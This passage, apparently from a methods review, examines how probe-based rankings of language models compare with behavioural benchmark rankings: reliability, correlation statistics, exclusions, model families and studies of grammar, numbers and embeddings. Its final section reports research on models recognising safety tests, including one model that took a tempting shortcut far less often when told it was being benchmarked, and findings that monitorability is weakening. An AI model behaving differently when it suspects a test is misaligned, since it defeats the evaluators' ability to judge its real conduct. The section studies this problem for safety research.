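Hardy and colleagues found the same kind of limit in agent benchmarks, where each model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Across benchmarks, the reliability of the rankings ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for combinations of model and scaffold, but only from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10, because most of the uncertainty came from testing so few scaffolds. A benchmark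 can therefore reliably rank the combinations it tested and still be a poor guide to how the models rank in general.

Graders can also limit a benchmark's reliability. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers. On three of four benchmarks, two judges and 30 items gave higher reliability than one judge could reach with any number of items.

Some researchers correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_xR_y}$. This works only if the reliability estimates $R_x$ and $R_y$ are accurate. If both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.50, but an evaluator who underestimates both as 0.5 gets 0.80. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in short questionnaires, whose underestimated reliabilities inflated the corrected correlations between people's answers.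 Evaluators should always report the uncorrected correlation beside the corrected one.

### How well a ranking agrees with itself

An evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring how far a ranking changes when the items change. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, did this for a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items relevant to a particular use, such as solving puzzles. They ranked eight models on the items the tool found and on an established benchmark for the same use. They then averaged three versions of Kendall's tau over 50 random draws:

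- **Agreement between the two tests:** the ranking from the retrieved items against the ranking from an equally large random sample of the benchmark.
- **Ceiling:** the ranking from the full benchmark against the ranking from a random sample of it, about as large as the retrieved set.
- **Repeatability:** the rankings from two random samples of the benchmark, both of that size.

They define rank divergence as the ceiling minus the agreement. A tau of 0.4 between two tests would leave little divergence to explain if the ceiling were 0.45, but a lot if it were 0.9.

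Agreement was high for some uses and low for others. In some cases it was close to zero or negative, even though people had judged the retrieved items relevant. For example, some of the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism came almost last on retrieved text-completion items about the same religion. Repeatability was close to its maximum on most tasks, so small samples couldn't explain the disagreement.

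For a probe and a benchmark, repeatability is a fairer comparison than the ceiling, which makes agreement look better by comparing a sample with a larger set that contains it. To measure repeatability, the evaluator can divide the test items into two random halves, rank the models on each half by probe score, and calculate tau between the two rankings. Repeating this with the behavioural scores shows how stable each ranking is on its own. Rankings from half the items are noisier than rankings from all of them, so these taus slightly understate the stability of the full rankings. But they leave out noise from the prompt and the probe, because both halves use the same ones.

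### A few unusual models

With so few models, one or two can determine the result. The simplest check is to recompute the correlation with each model left out in turn. For Manek's data, tau then ranges from −0.29 without Gemma 27B to 0.02 without either Qwen 1.5B or Qwen 3B, so leaving out any single model does not produce a strong correlation.

Leaving out several models changes the result much more. Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 3B scored below chance, and without them tau is 0.22. Llama 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items, and leaving it out too raises tau to 0.50. The table shows these results along with some comparisons between families.

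| Models included | Number | Pairs that agree | Tau | Exact two-sided p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 11 | 24 of 55 | −0.13 | 0.65 |
| Without the two below chance | 9 | 22 of 36 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Without those two and Llama 1B | 8 | 21 of 28 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Qwen only | 6 | 4 of 15 | −0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gemma only | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Without Qwen | 5 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
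| Without Gemma | 8 | 9 of 28 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| Without Llama | 9 | 16 of 36 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

Each exclusion has a reasonable justification. A model that guesses gets a random place in the behavioural ranking, and a model that often fails to answer gets an accuracy based on fewer items, which it may find unusually easy or hard. But the three excluded models also have the three highest probe scores and are among the four least accurate, so excluding them removes much of the disagreement that the study was meant to measure. Of the 165 ways to drop three of the eleven models, this one gives the highest tau. Dropping Gemma 2B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 14B instead gives the lowest, −0.64.

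The cutoff is also hard to defend. With 400 items, accuracies of 0.475 and 0.492 are well within the range that guessing would produce, but so are the accuracies of Gemma 27B and both Llama models, which are just above 0.5. Excluding all five for the same reason leaves six models and a tau of 0.33.

An evaluator who chooses exclusions after seeing the scores can therefore get almost any answer. Evaluators should fix the exclusion rules in advance and, where possible, use rules that don't depend on the scores. For example, excluding every model with fewer than 90% usable answers would have removed only Llama 1B, giving a tau of −0.07. Evaluators should also report the result for the full set of models.

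### Models from the same family

Manek's two rankings order the three Gemma models identically (rho = 1) but tend to order the six Qwen models in reverse (rho = −0.60). The overall correlation combines these opposite patterns, so it describes neither family well, although neither family's correlation is statistically significant by itself.

The p-values and intervals above treat the eleven models as separate pieces of evidence, but a single choice by a developer can affect every model in a family. For example, if a developer's training made its models write cautious answers, the whole family's accuracy could fall without any change in the probe readings. If this happened to the six Qwen models, all six would show the effect of one cause. If the models within each family were practically identical, the eleven models would amount to only three observations.

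Linguists have the same problem because languages inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) addresses it with a hierarchical model, which divides each feature of a language into a part shared by the family and a part particular to the language. The model can then estimate one correlation between families and another within them. The paper found a positive correlation between families in where languages place affixes and adpositions (words such as "in" and "on"), but could not establish whether there was one within families. A probe study could use this method with enough families of AI models, but three are far too few.

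A simpler method is to resample whole families, just as the evaluator resamples groups of test items to estimate the error in a probe score. Each time a family is drawn, all its models enter the sample. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting tau-b values.

Manek's three families allow 27 equally likely draws. Drawing Gemma three times gives a tau-b of 1, and drawing Llama three times gives −1, because the two Llama models are in opposite orders in the two rankings. Each of these draws has a 3.7% chance, more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end. The interval therefore runs from −1 to 1, so nothing can be concluded from three families about how the rankings would compare in other families. Adding a model from each of ten more families would help far more than adding more Qwen models, which would make little difference.

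It isn't always obvious which models are related, since one developer may train a model on another's outputs. PhyloLM, a method that Yax and colleagues published in 2024, estimates relatedness from the text that models write. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as the model's version of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applies PhyloLM to 30 models and notes a weakness with chat models, because the first four characters of their replies are mostly a polite opening. PhyloLM is a useful check on family labels but not a replacement for them.

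### Model size as a common cause

Two scores can also correlate because both depend on a third thing, most often the size of the model. A partial correlation estimates how far two scores would still correlate among models of the same size:

$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}},$$

where $s$ is size. With Spearman's rho in place of each $r$, the formula gives a partial rank correlation.

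In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They calculated three internal measures that need no labels, rather than fitting probes. One was the entropy floor, the lowest average uncertainty a model reached about the next token as it read further into a text. Models with lower floors did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods (rho = −0.80, p = 0.017).

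Larger models tended to have lower entropy floors. When Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for the logarithm of parameter count, rho shrank from −0.80 to −0.29, with a p-value of 0.48. The original correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the internal measure tracks truthfulness, because it could reflect the many other ways in which larger models differ from smaller ones.

Two other correlations survived the same check. The other internal measures, effective rank and participation ratio, describe how widely a model's hidden states spread across dimensions. Models with more compact hidden states were better at continuing symbol sequences such as DYDYDY, with partial correlations of −0.82 and −0.90. However, the researchers had designed this task with those measures in mind. On an established task of closing brackets, the correlation with effective rank weakened from −0.69 to −0.55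 and was not significant before or after the control.

With only eight models, the approximate interval around the partial correlation of −0.29 runs from −0.86 to 0.61, so model size may explain nearly all of the original correlation or only a small part of it. The entropy floor's correlation with a test of resolving ambiguous words was −0.79 in the main analysis, but it ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 when the researchers changed the lengths of text used to calculate the floor.

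In Manek's data, model size has a rho of −0.52 with the probe score and 0.24 with accuracy. Because these correlations have opposite signs, size explains part of the negative correlation between the two rankings. Controlling for size changes their rho from −0.26 to −0.17, which is weaker but still negative.

Controlling for model size isn't always right. If larger models really are better at the construct, and both tests detect this, then the control removes some genuine agreement. An evaluator who wants to know whether a probe could replace a benchmark needs the ordinary correlation. The partial correlation shows whether the probe adds any information beyond the parameter count.

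### A narrow range of scores

Two good tests can have a weak correlation if the models are too similar. Suppose two scores have a Pearson correlation of $r$ across all models, and an evaluator picks a set in which one score varies less. If $u$ is its standard deviation in the chosen set divided by its standard deviation across all models, the correlation in the chosen set is about

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

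If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, halving the spread of the models' scores on one measure reduces a correlation of $r = 0.8$ to 0.55. This is one reason Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less about models with neighbouring ranks.

Manek's behavioural scores have this problem at the bottom of the scale, where five of the eleven are close to chance. If those five models were all guessing, no probe could predict their order, whatever their hidden states contained. One outlier, Gemma 2B, also widens the range of scores, and without it the reliability of the accuracies falls from 0.91 to 0.76. Reliability based on scores can therefore be too optimistic for a rank correlation, because a single outlier raises it without making the order of the other models clearer.

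A wide range of question difficulty can also make a correlation misleading. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions, then compared their confidence with their results. Confidence seemed to track performance, but the relationship collapsed when they removed the items that all the models agreed on, such as trivial and impossible ones. There was also a small association between being the more confident of two models and being right on a given item, but it vanished when they controlled for the models' overall accuracy. The models' confidence mostly reflected how hard a question was for models in general.

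The same thing could happen when comparing probes with benchmarks. Adding some very weak models would raise the correlation without helping the evaluator choose between the better ones. It is best to choose a range of models that suits the decision the ranking is for, and items that are neither too easy nor too hard for those models.

### What to report beside the coefficient

A correlation between a probe ranking and a behavioural ranking is much easier to interpret with the following beside it:

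- the number of models and families, the number of pairs that agree, and the exact p-value
- a 95% interval, and the smallest true correlation that the study had an 80% chance of detecting
- the repeatability of each ranking, with a note of which noise it covers
- the range of results when each model and each family is left out, and any exclusions planned in advance
- the correlation within each family that has enough models, and the partial correlation controlling for size
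- a plot of the scores, which shows outliers and models bunched near chance or near a perfect score

Giving each model's range of plausible ranks is also useful. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares each model with every other on the same items, corrects for the number of comparisons, and counts how many of the others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. A model that is significantly worse than one of its ten rivals and significantly better than five could rank anywhere from second to sixth.

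Randomly redrawing the test items is a less reliable way to estimate these ranges. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals from redraws contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Their method achieved 98% even with ties. Redraws are still useful for estimating the error in each score.

For Manek's table, a short report could read: "Across 11 models from three families, the probe and the prompt ranked 24 of 55 pairs in the same order (tau −0.13, 95% interval −0.55 to 0.35, exact p = 0.65). The interval was calculated as if the models were independent. Leaving out one family at a time gave tau values from −0.36 to 0.20. Five models answered at about chance level."

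## Studies of grammar, reasoning and number skills

The largest direct comparison of probes with behaviour, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), tested English grammar in 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It found almost no relationship between how well a probe recovers sentence structure and how often a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Studies of other skills have reported moderate or strong agreement.

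### Sentence structure and grammatical choices

The behavioural test was BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is grammatical, but the same sentence ending in "donates" is not. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so it doesn't have to follow instructions or write anything.

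The probes tried to recover each sentence's dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased cats", the links are The–dog, dog–chased and chased–cats. The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "The" and "cats" are three apart. The main probe, called the structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ that makes

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

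as close as possible to the distance between words $i$ and $j$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are their hidden states. Software then builds a tree by joining up all the words with the smallest possible total distance.

Suppose the probe puts "dog" and "cats" 0.9 apart, "The" and "dog" 1.0, "dog" and "chased" 1.1, and "chased" and "cats" 1.3. The tree then links "cats" to "dog" instead of to "chased". Two of the three links are correct, so the probe scores 0.67 on this sentence.

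Agarwal and colleagues also used two variants. The orthogonal probe rotates and rescales the hidden states instead of multiplying them by an unrestricted matrix. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on, including the direction of the link. They fitted all the probes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences, and ran them on BLiMP's grammatical sentences but not its ungrammatical ones. Both scores therefore come from the same grammatical sentences.

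They added a control task without syntax. Its probe predicts the distance between two words in GloVe, a set of word embeddings, and compares only words with the same part of speech. If the control predicted BLiMP accuracy as well as the syntax probes did, the general quality of a model's hidden states could explain both results.

None of the three syntax probes significantly predicted a model's overall accuracy on BLiMP. The adjusted $R^2$, which estimates how much of the variation in accuracy a probe explains after allowing for chance, was 0.049 for the structural probe, 0.035 for the orthogonal probe and −0.033 for the head-word probe. With one predictor and 32 models, these values correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.28, 0.26 and 0.00.

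The same conversion works for individual phenomena. The table gives results for the structural probe and the control probe at the same layers.

| BLiMP phenomenon | Structural probe, $r$ | Control probe, $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of BLiMP | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Anaphor agreement ("herself" or "himself") | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Binding (which noun "herself" can refer to) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Filler–gap (linking "who" to its place in the sentence) | about 0 | −0.13 |
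| Subject–verb agreement | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) | −0.46 | −0.12 |
| Irregular forms ("broke" or "broken") | −0.06 | 0.57 |

The structural probe correlated significantly only with anaphor agreement after correction for 13 tests. The orthogonal probe also correlated significantly with anaphor agreement, while the head-word probe had no significant correlations. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about the anaphor result because nearly all the models scored above 93% on those pairs and because the control probe had an even stronger correlation with irregular forms. A probe without syntax can evidently predict a grammar score by chance or through something else the two have in common.

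The control results are the strongest evidence against using these probes as a measure of grammar. Across all of BLiMP, the control predicted accuracy almost as well as the structural probe. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted the control at the head-word probe's layers instead, its correlation with overall accuracy was about 0.38 (p = 0.031), while the head-word probe's was zero.

### How much the grammar study rules out

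Agarwal and colleagues conclude that syntactic probing does not predict grammatical behaviour, and that targeted tests such as BLiMP should be the gold standard for judging a model's grammar. Their data support a weaker version of the first claim, that a strong correlation is unlikely. An evaluator would need a strong correlation to replace BLiMP with a probe. The 95% interval for the structural probe's correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. A study of 32 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.48. For the head-word probe, even a correlation of 0.4 is outside the interval.

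The models' accuracies were also close together, from about 0.78 to 0.86. Sampling error explains little of the weak correlation, because with 67,000 pairs it is only about 0.15 percentage points for each accuracy. The narrow range may explain more. If a wider set of models had accuracies twice as spread out and the relationship were otherwise the same, a correlation of 0.28 would become about 0.50, but that would not help anyone choose among these 32 models.

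The probes did not fully agree with each other either. On BLiMP sentences, the structural and orthogonal probes ranked the models similarly (rho = 0.87), but the structural and head-word probes gave noticeably different rankings (rho = 0.52), even though both were probes for the same trees. It would be surprising if either of those two had matched a behavioural test much more closely than they matched each other.

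Another problem is that the two scores measure different amounts of grammar. The probe score covers every link in the sentence, but getting a BLiMP pair right may depend on only one. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on four difficult sets of pairs. For example, in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", so the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". For each sentence, they checked whether the probe found the critical link and whether the model got the pair right. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched (both right or both wrong) only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

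That match rate is about what would be expected if the two outcomes were unrelated. If a probe finds the link in 70% of sentences and the model gets 60% of pairs right, they will match by chance in $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$ of cases. The match rate is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the overall correlation, because it compares sentences within each model and so doesn't depend on how much the models differ. But it is a crude measure, because it can be high by chance. If the probe and the model were each right 90% of the time, they would match in 82% of cases even if their results were unrelated. A measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would be easier to interpret.

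In another within-model test, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs a model got right with those on sentences from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores for the pairs they got right. The comparison could not have shown much in some of the other sets, because a model that gets 98% of 1,000 pairs right has only 20 wrong pairs to compare.

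These results don't establish that the models fail to represent sentence structure, or that BLiMP measures grammar better than the probes do. A model might choose the right verb from the nearest plausible noun, or from sentence structure stored in a form these probes can't detect. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of probe could give different results.

### Probes against a leaderboard and against prompts

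Waldis and colleagues published Holmes, a collection of probing datasets, in 2024. Its ranking of models was compared with two behavioural rankings, and the level of agreement differed greatly between them. One was the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models on tests such as MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. The table shows Kendall's tau between the leaderboard and Holmes's ranking for each type of phenomenon.

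| Type of phenomenon in Holmes | Example | Tau with the leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | detecting a negated sentence | 0.78 |
| Morphology | agreement of subject and verb | 0.65 |
| Syntax, semantics and discourse | parts of speech; semantic roles; choosing the next sentence | 0.55 to 0.58 |

A tau of 0.55 means that two rankings order about 77% of model pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.78 means 89%. If the scores roughly follow normal curves, a tau of 0.55 corresponds to a rho of about 0.74, almost the same as the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of behavioural benchmarks.

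Waldis and colleagues take the higher figure for reasoning as a sign that models' reasoning abilities are reflected in their hidden states. The result fits that explanation, but others are possible. Detecting negation and solving a mathematics problem are both "reasoning" only in a broad sense, and the two tests share no questions. In the two model families where Waldis and colleagues compared many sizes, larger models also tended to do better in Holmes. If larger models also score higher on the leaderboard, size could produce much of the agreement.

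For the other comparison, Waldis and colleagues used BLiMP tasks that appear in both Holmes and HELM, another benchmark collection. HELM's version tests grammar by prompting the model. Tau for this comparison was only 0.05.

Most of the prompted scores were below the random baseline. As with the models near chance in Manek's table, such low scores would have weakened the correlation whatever the probes measured. Suppose a probe ranks ten models perfectly by their knowledge of grammar, but seven don't understand the prompt and guess. Of the 45 pairs of models, 21 consist of two guessing models, and on average half of these pairs agree and half disagree. The other 24 pairs all agree, so tau averages $24/45 = 0.53$ instead of 1. If all ten guess, it averages 0.

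Guessing alone rarely produces scores well below chance. The scoring may count unusable replies as wrong, which would explain why Llama 3.2 1B scored about 30% in Manek's table. The ranking would then mostly reflect how well models follow the required format, and it could be perfectly repeatable without measuring grammar at all.

Waldis and colleagues conclude that prompting can't replace probing for this purpose. The floor-level scores are good evidence that the prompted test failed, but they don't show that the probes succeeded. Behavioural tests can also use log-probabilities, and Waldis and colleagues note that HELM scored BLiMP this way as a workaround. Agarwal and colleagues did the same, and their models scored well above chance. Probe and BLiMP results were still only weakly correlated, so floor-level scores can't be the only reason they disagree. However, the two studies used different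 probes. Holmes turns BLiMP into labelled examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, while Agarwal and colleagues measured how well the probe recovered trees. Nobody has shown how Holmes's probes would compare with probability scores on the same BLiMP pairs and models.

Holmes also points to a possible problem with mixing architectures in a probe ranking. In encoders, such as BERT, each word's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence, while in decoders, such as GPT-2 and Llama, it can draw only on that word and those before it. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders beat other models on the probes 52% of the time, while decoders did so 21% of the time. Even decoders up to 700 times larger did not match the encoders on the parts of speech of very common words. A probe ranking can therefore put a small, old encoder above a much more capable decoder.

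The grammar study included 21 decoders, seven encoders and four models that combine the two designs. It had to score the encoders differently because they don't predict a sentence from left to right. If architecture shifts the probe score and the BLiMP score by different amounts, pooling all 32 models could hide a correlation among the decoders. Calculating the correlation for the decoders alone would be a simple way to check.

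### Comparing numbers written in different ways

The case for agreement is stronger in a study of numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,600 questions, such as whether $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580 is larger. A linear probe predicted the larger number from the model's hidden state at the end of each question.

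The probes were right at least 93% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues averaged the probes' performance over the first three layers of each model and report that, across the seven models, this average correlated strongly with the accuracy of the models' answers. The correlation was strong both for probes that predict the size of a number and for probes that predict which number is larger.

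They chose early layers because information that appears late in a model may not affect the answer. This is plausible, but they describe it as speculation, and probes at those layers still performed poorly. The choice of layers also matters because there are only seven models. Unrelated rankings of seven models have a tau of at least 0.52 about 7% of the time, so anyone who tried many combinations of layers would have a good chance of finding one that appeared to agree by luck.

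The relationship is weaker for the more accurate probes. The table gives the accuracies Yuchi and colleagues report for each model's answers and for its classification probe.

| Model | Answers correct | Rank | Probe correct | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 1 | 98.9% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 2 | 97.4% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8% | 3 | 95.6% | 5 |
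| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 4 | 94.8% | 6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 5 | 93.5% | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 6 | 98.4% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 7 | 96.4% | 4 |

The two rankings agree on 14 of the 21 pairs, so tau is 0.33 and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.38. Rho is 0.32 and Pearson's $r$ is 0.45. The interval for tau runs from −0.38 to 0.80, which is too wide to tell whether the rankings are related.

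Every disagreement between the two rankings involves Llama 2 or Mistral, and the other five models are in the same order in both. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, whatever the numbers were, so their accuracy was close to 50%. The prompt contained one worked example, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in it, Llama 2 always chose the first number instead, because it was copying the position of the correct answer in the example.

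With five models, perfect agreement would have a p-value of 0.017 if the evaluator had planned the exclusion. Here the exclusion came after the results, and it is the only one of the 21 ways to drop two models that gives perfect agreement. But it has a good justification that doesn't depend on the probe scores. An evaluator could decide in advance to leave out any model that chooses the same position on at least 95% of questions, or could randomise the position of the correct answer in the example. Giving the models more worked examples would also help. With up to five, all the models became more accurate, and Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo lost their preference for one position.

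The two scores also used slightly different prompts. The models answered prompts that included a worked example, but the probes used hidden states from prompts without one. The probes therefore did not use the hidden states that produced the answers, even though the questions were matched.

Yuchi and colleagues went beyond correlation by training the models to have hidden states that a probe could read more easily. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task minimises the language-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. They added the probe's own loss:

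$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}.$$

Average accuracy was 57.3% before fine-tuning, 91.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 94.8% after fine-tuning with the extra term. Six of the seven models did better with the term than without it, and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. This is some evidence that clearer information in the hidden states leads to better answers. It isn't conclusive, because the training could have changed other things too, and Yuchi and colleagues did not alter the hidden states directly while the models were answering.

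Neither the original answers nor the probes would have helped much in choosing a model to fine-tune for this task. Ordinary fine-tuning moved Mistral from last place, at 50.0%, to third, at 95.7%. Of the 21 pairs of models, the original answers ranked only 8 in the same order as after fine-tuning. The probe ranking matched that order for 11 pairs, which is no better than chance.

In number studies, too, a high probe score covers only a narrow skill. Probes trained to predict the size of ordinary decimals from Mistral's hidden states did much worse on numbers in scientific notation ($R^2$ = 0.56), and those trained on scientific notation did worse still on decimals (0.34). Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues argue in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that earlier probes often failed to recover exact numbers because they didn't suit the wave-like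 patterns in which models store numbers. A probe designed for those patterns recovered numbers almost perfectly from several models' input embeddings, and its accuracy explained a large part of the models' errors. This links models' internal information to their mistakes, but it doesn't compare how probes and benchmarks rank models.

### Ranking models without labels

Some internal measures, like the entropy floor that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, need no labels. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) tried to predict how 25 models would rank on 30 tasks from the embedding benchmark MTEB. The tasks include classifying text, finding relevant documents and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers ran each task's texts through the models and measured how the hidden states changed from layer to layer, without using the correct answers.

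Their best measure compares the first set of hidden states with the last. At each of these two points, they found the main directions along which the hidden states varied across the texts. They then measured the angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ between the two sets of directions and combined them into one distance:

$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2}.$$

The distance $d$ is 0 if the model keeps the same main directions throughout, and it grows as the final directions turn away from the original ones. Models with larger distances tended to score higher on MTEB. Spearman's rho averaged 0.64 over the 30 tasks and was significant on 28 of them. It averaged 0.58 for a measure of how much each text kept the same nearest neighbours in the later layers, and 0.52 for a measure of how closely the grouping of texts at each layer resembled the final grouping.

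These measures are not probes, but they show that hidden states can predict a behavioural ranking fairly well under unusually favourable conditions. An embedding model's output is a hidden state, or an average of several, so the score does not depend on how well the model follows a prompt or writes an answer. In MTEB's classification tasks, the software also fits a simple classifier to the embeddings, which makes the behavioural score very similar to a probe score.

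The distance $d$ could also reflect the number of directions, $k$, rather than how the model processes text. This number is the smallest that captures 95% of the variation in the final layer, so it differs between models. Because no angle can exceed a right angle, $d$ can be at most about $1.57\sqrt{k}$, which is 15.7 with 100 directions and 31.4 with 400. Part of the correlation may therefore come from better models spreading their final hidden states over more dimensions. An evaluator would want to check whether $k$ or model size predicts MTEB scores just as well.

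Architecture could also explain the agreement. Thirteen of the models were built on encoders and 12 on decoders. If a measure only separated the two groups, and every model in one group beat every model in the other on MTEB, rho would average 0.75. Jiang and colleagues found that a measure closely related to the weakest of their three averaged about 250 for decoder-based models and 100 for encoder-based ones. Correlations within each group would show how much of the agreement remains when architecture is held constant.

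Jiang and colleagues also compared the measures with MMLU scores for six ordinary language models. The best measure had a rho of 0.64, but with six models the interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.96. They treat this only as a check that the relationship has the same direction.

### Why the studies give different answers

Some of the disagreement between these studies may be due to chance. The structural probe's correlation with BLiMP is 0.28, while the average for embedding models is 0.64. A rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10, even before allowing for related models. The number study is so small that its results are compatible with both correlations.

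The largest contrast is within Holmes, where tau was at least 0.55 against the leaderboard but 0.05 against prompted BLiMP. Agreement was therefore weaker in the comparison with matched tasks, the opposite of the result in the studies of bias. Matching tasks can't improve agreement if the models fail to understand the behavioural test, and general ability may explain the stronger agreement with the leaderboard.

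The grammar study avoided floor effects and used the same sentences for both scores, so its weak result probably owes more to the narrow range of accuracies and to the difference between recovering a whole syntax tree and choosing one word. In the number study, the probe and the question tested the same comparison, and the remaining disagreement came from two models whose answers did not depend on the numbers. If the number result holds in a larger set of models, it would suggest that agreement depends on a close match between the probe's target and the decision the model has to make, as well as on using the same items for both scores.

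The table lists the comparisons. The intervals use Fisher's transformation and treat the models as independent, so they are too narrow. For Holmes, they also assume that all 59 models appear in both rankings, so the real intervals are wider still, especially for HELM, which covers fewer open-weight models. For the embedding models, the interval is for a single task with a rho of 0.64.

| Comparison | Construct | Models | Matched items? | Coefficient | 95% interval |
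| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal and colleagues, structural probe and BLiMP | Grammar | 32 | Yes | $r$ = 0.28 | −0.07 to 0.57 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, orthogonal probe and BLiMP | Grammar | 32 | Yes | $r$ = 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, head-word probe and BLiMP | Grammar | 32 | Yes | $r$ = 0.00 | −0.35 to 0.35 |
| Waldis and colleagues, probes and prompted BLiMP | Grammar | Up to 59 | Same tasks | tau = 0.05 | At least −0.12 to 0.22 |
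| Waldis and colleagues, syntax, semantics and discourse probes and the leaderboard | Language skills against general ability | Up to 59 | No | tau = 0.55 to 0.58 | At least 0.41 to 0.66 for the lowest |
| Waldis and colleagues, reasoning probes and the leaderboard | Reasoning against general ability | Up to 59 | No | tau = 0.78 | At least 0.70 to 0.84 |
| Yuchi and colleagues, classification probe and answers | Comparing numbers | 7 | Same questions, different prompts | tau = 0.33 | −0.38 to 0.80 |
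| Jiang and colleagues, layer distance and MTEB | Quality of text embeddings | 25 | Same task texts | mean rho = 0.64 | 0.32 to 0.83 |
| Jiang and colleagues, layer distance and MMLU | General knowledge | 6 | No | rho = 0.64 | −0.39 to 0.96 |

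## Studies of whether models recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, so it matters whether probes and behaviour agree on which models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that evaluation awareness could undermine the evidence from behavioural tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their developers release them. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes don't behave as their developers intend, including in one incident during UK AISI's own testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. Making tests more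 realistic only partly stops models from recognising them. In earlier work, UK AISI made its testing software hard for models to distinguish from real deployment, but when asked, the models could still reliably identify alignment tests by their tasks.

There is also some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

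Developers also look for test recognition inside their models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's report that internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little information about how that awareness changed what the model did.

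### The study of 37 models

Nayan and colleagues ran eight experiments on open-weight models from seven families, then correlated six of the resulting scores across models. These five matter most here:

| Measure | Material | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural detection | 500 chat conversations from tests or real use | AUROC of the model's judgements about which are tests |
| Format-controlled detection | 5,733 prompts that separate a prompt's format from its purpose | AUROC of the model's judgements |
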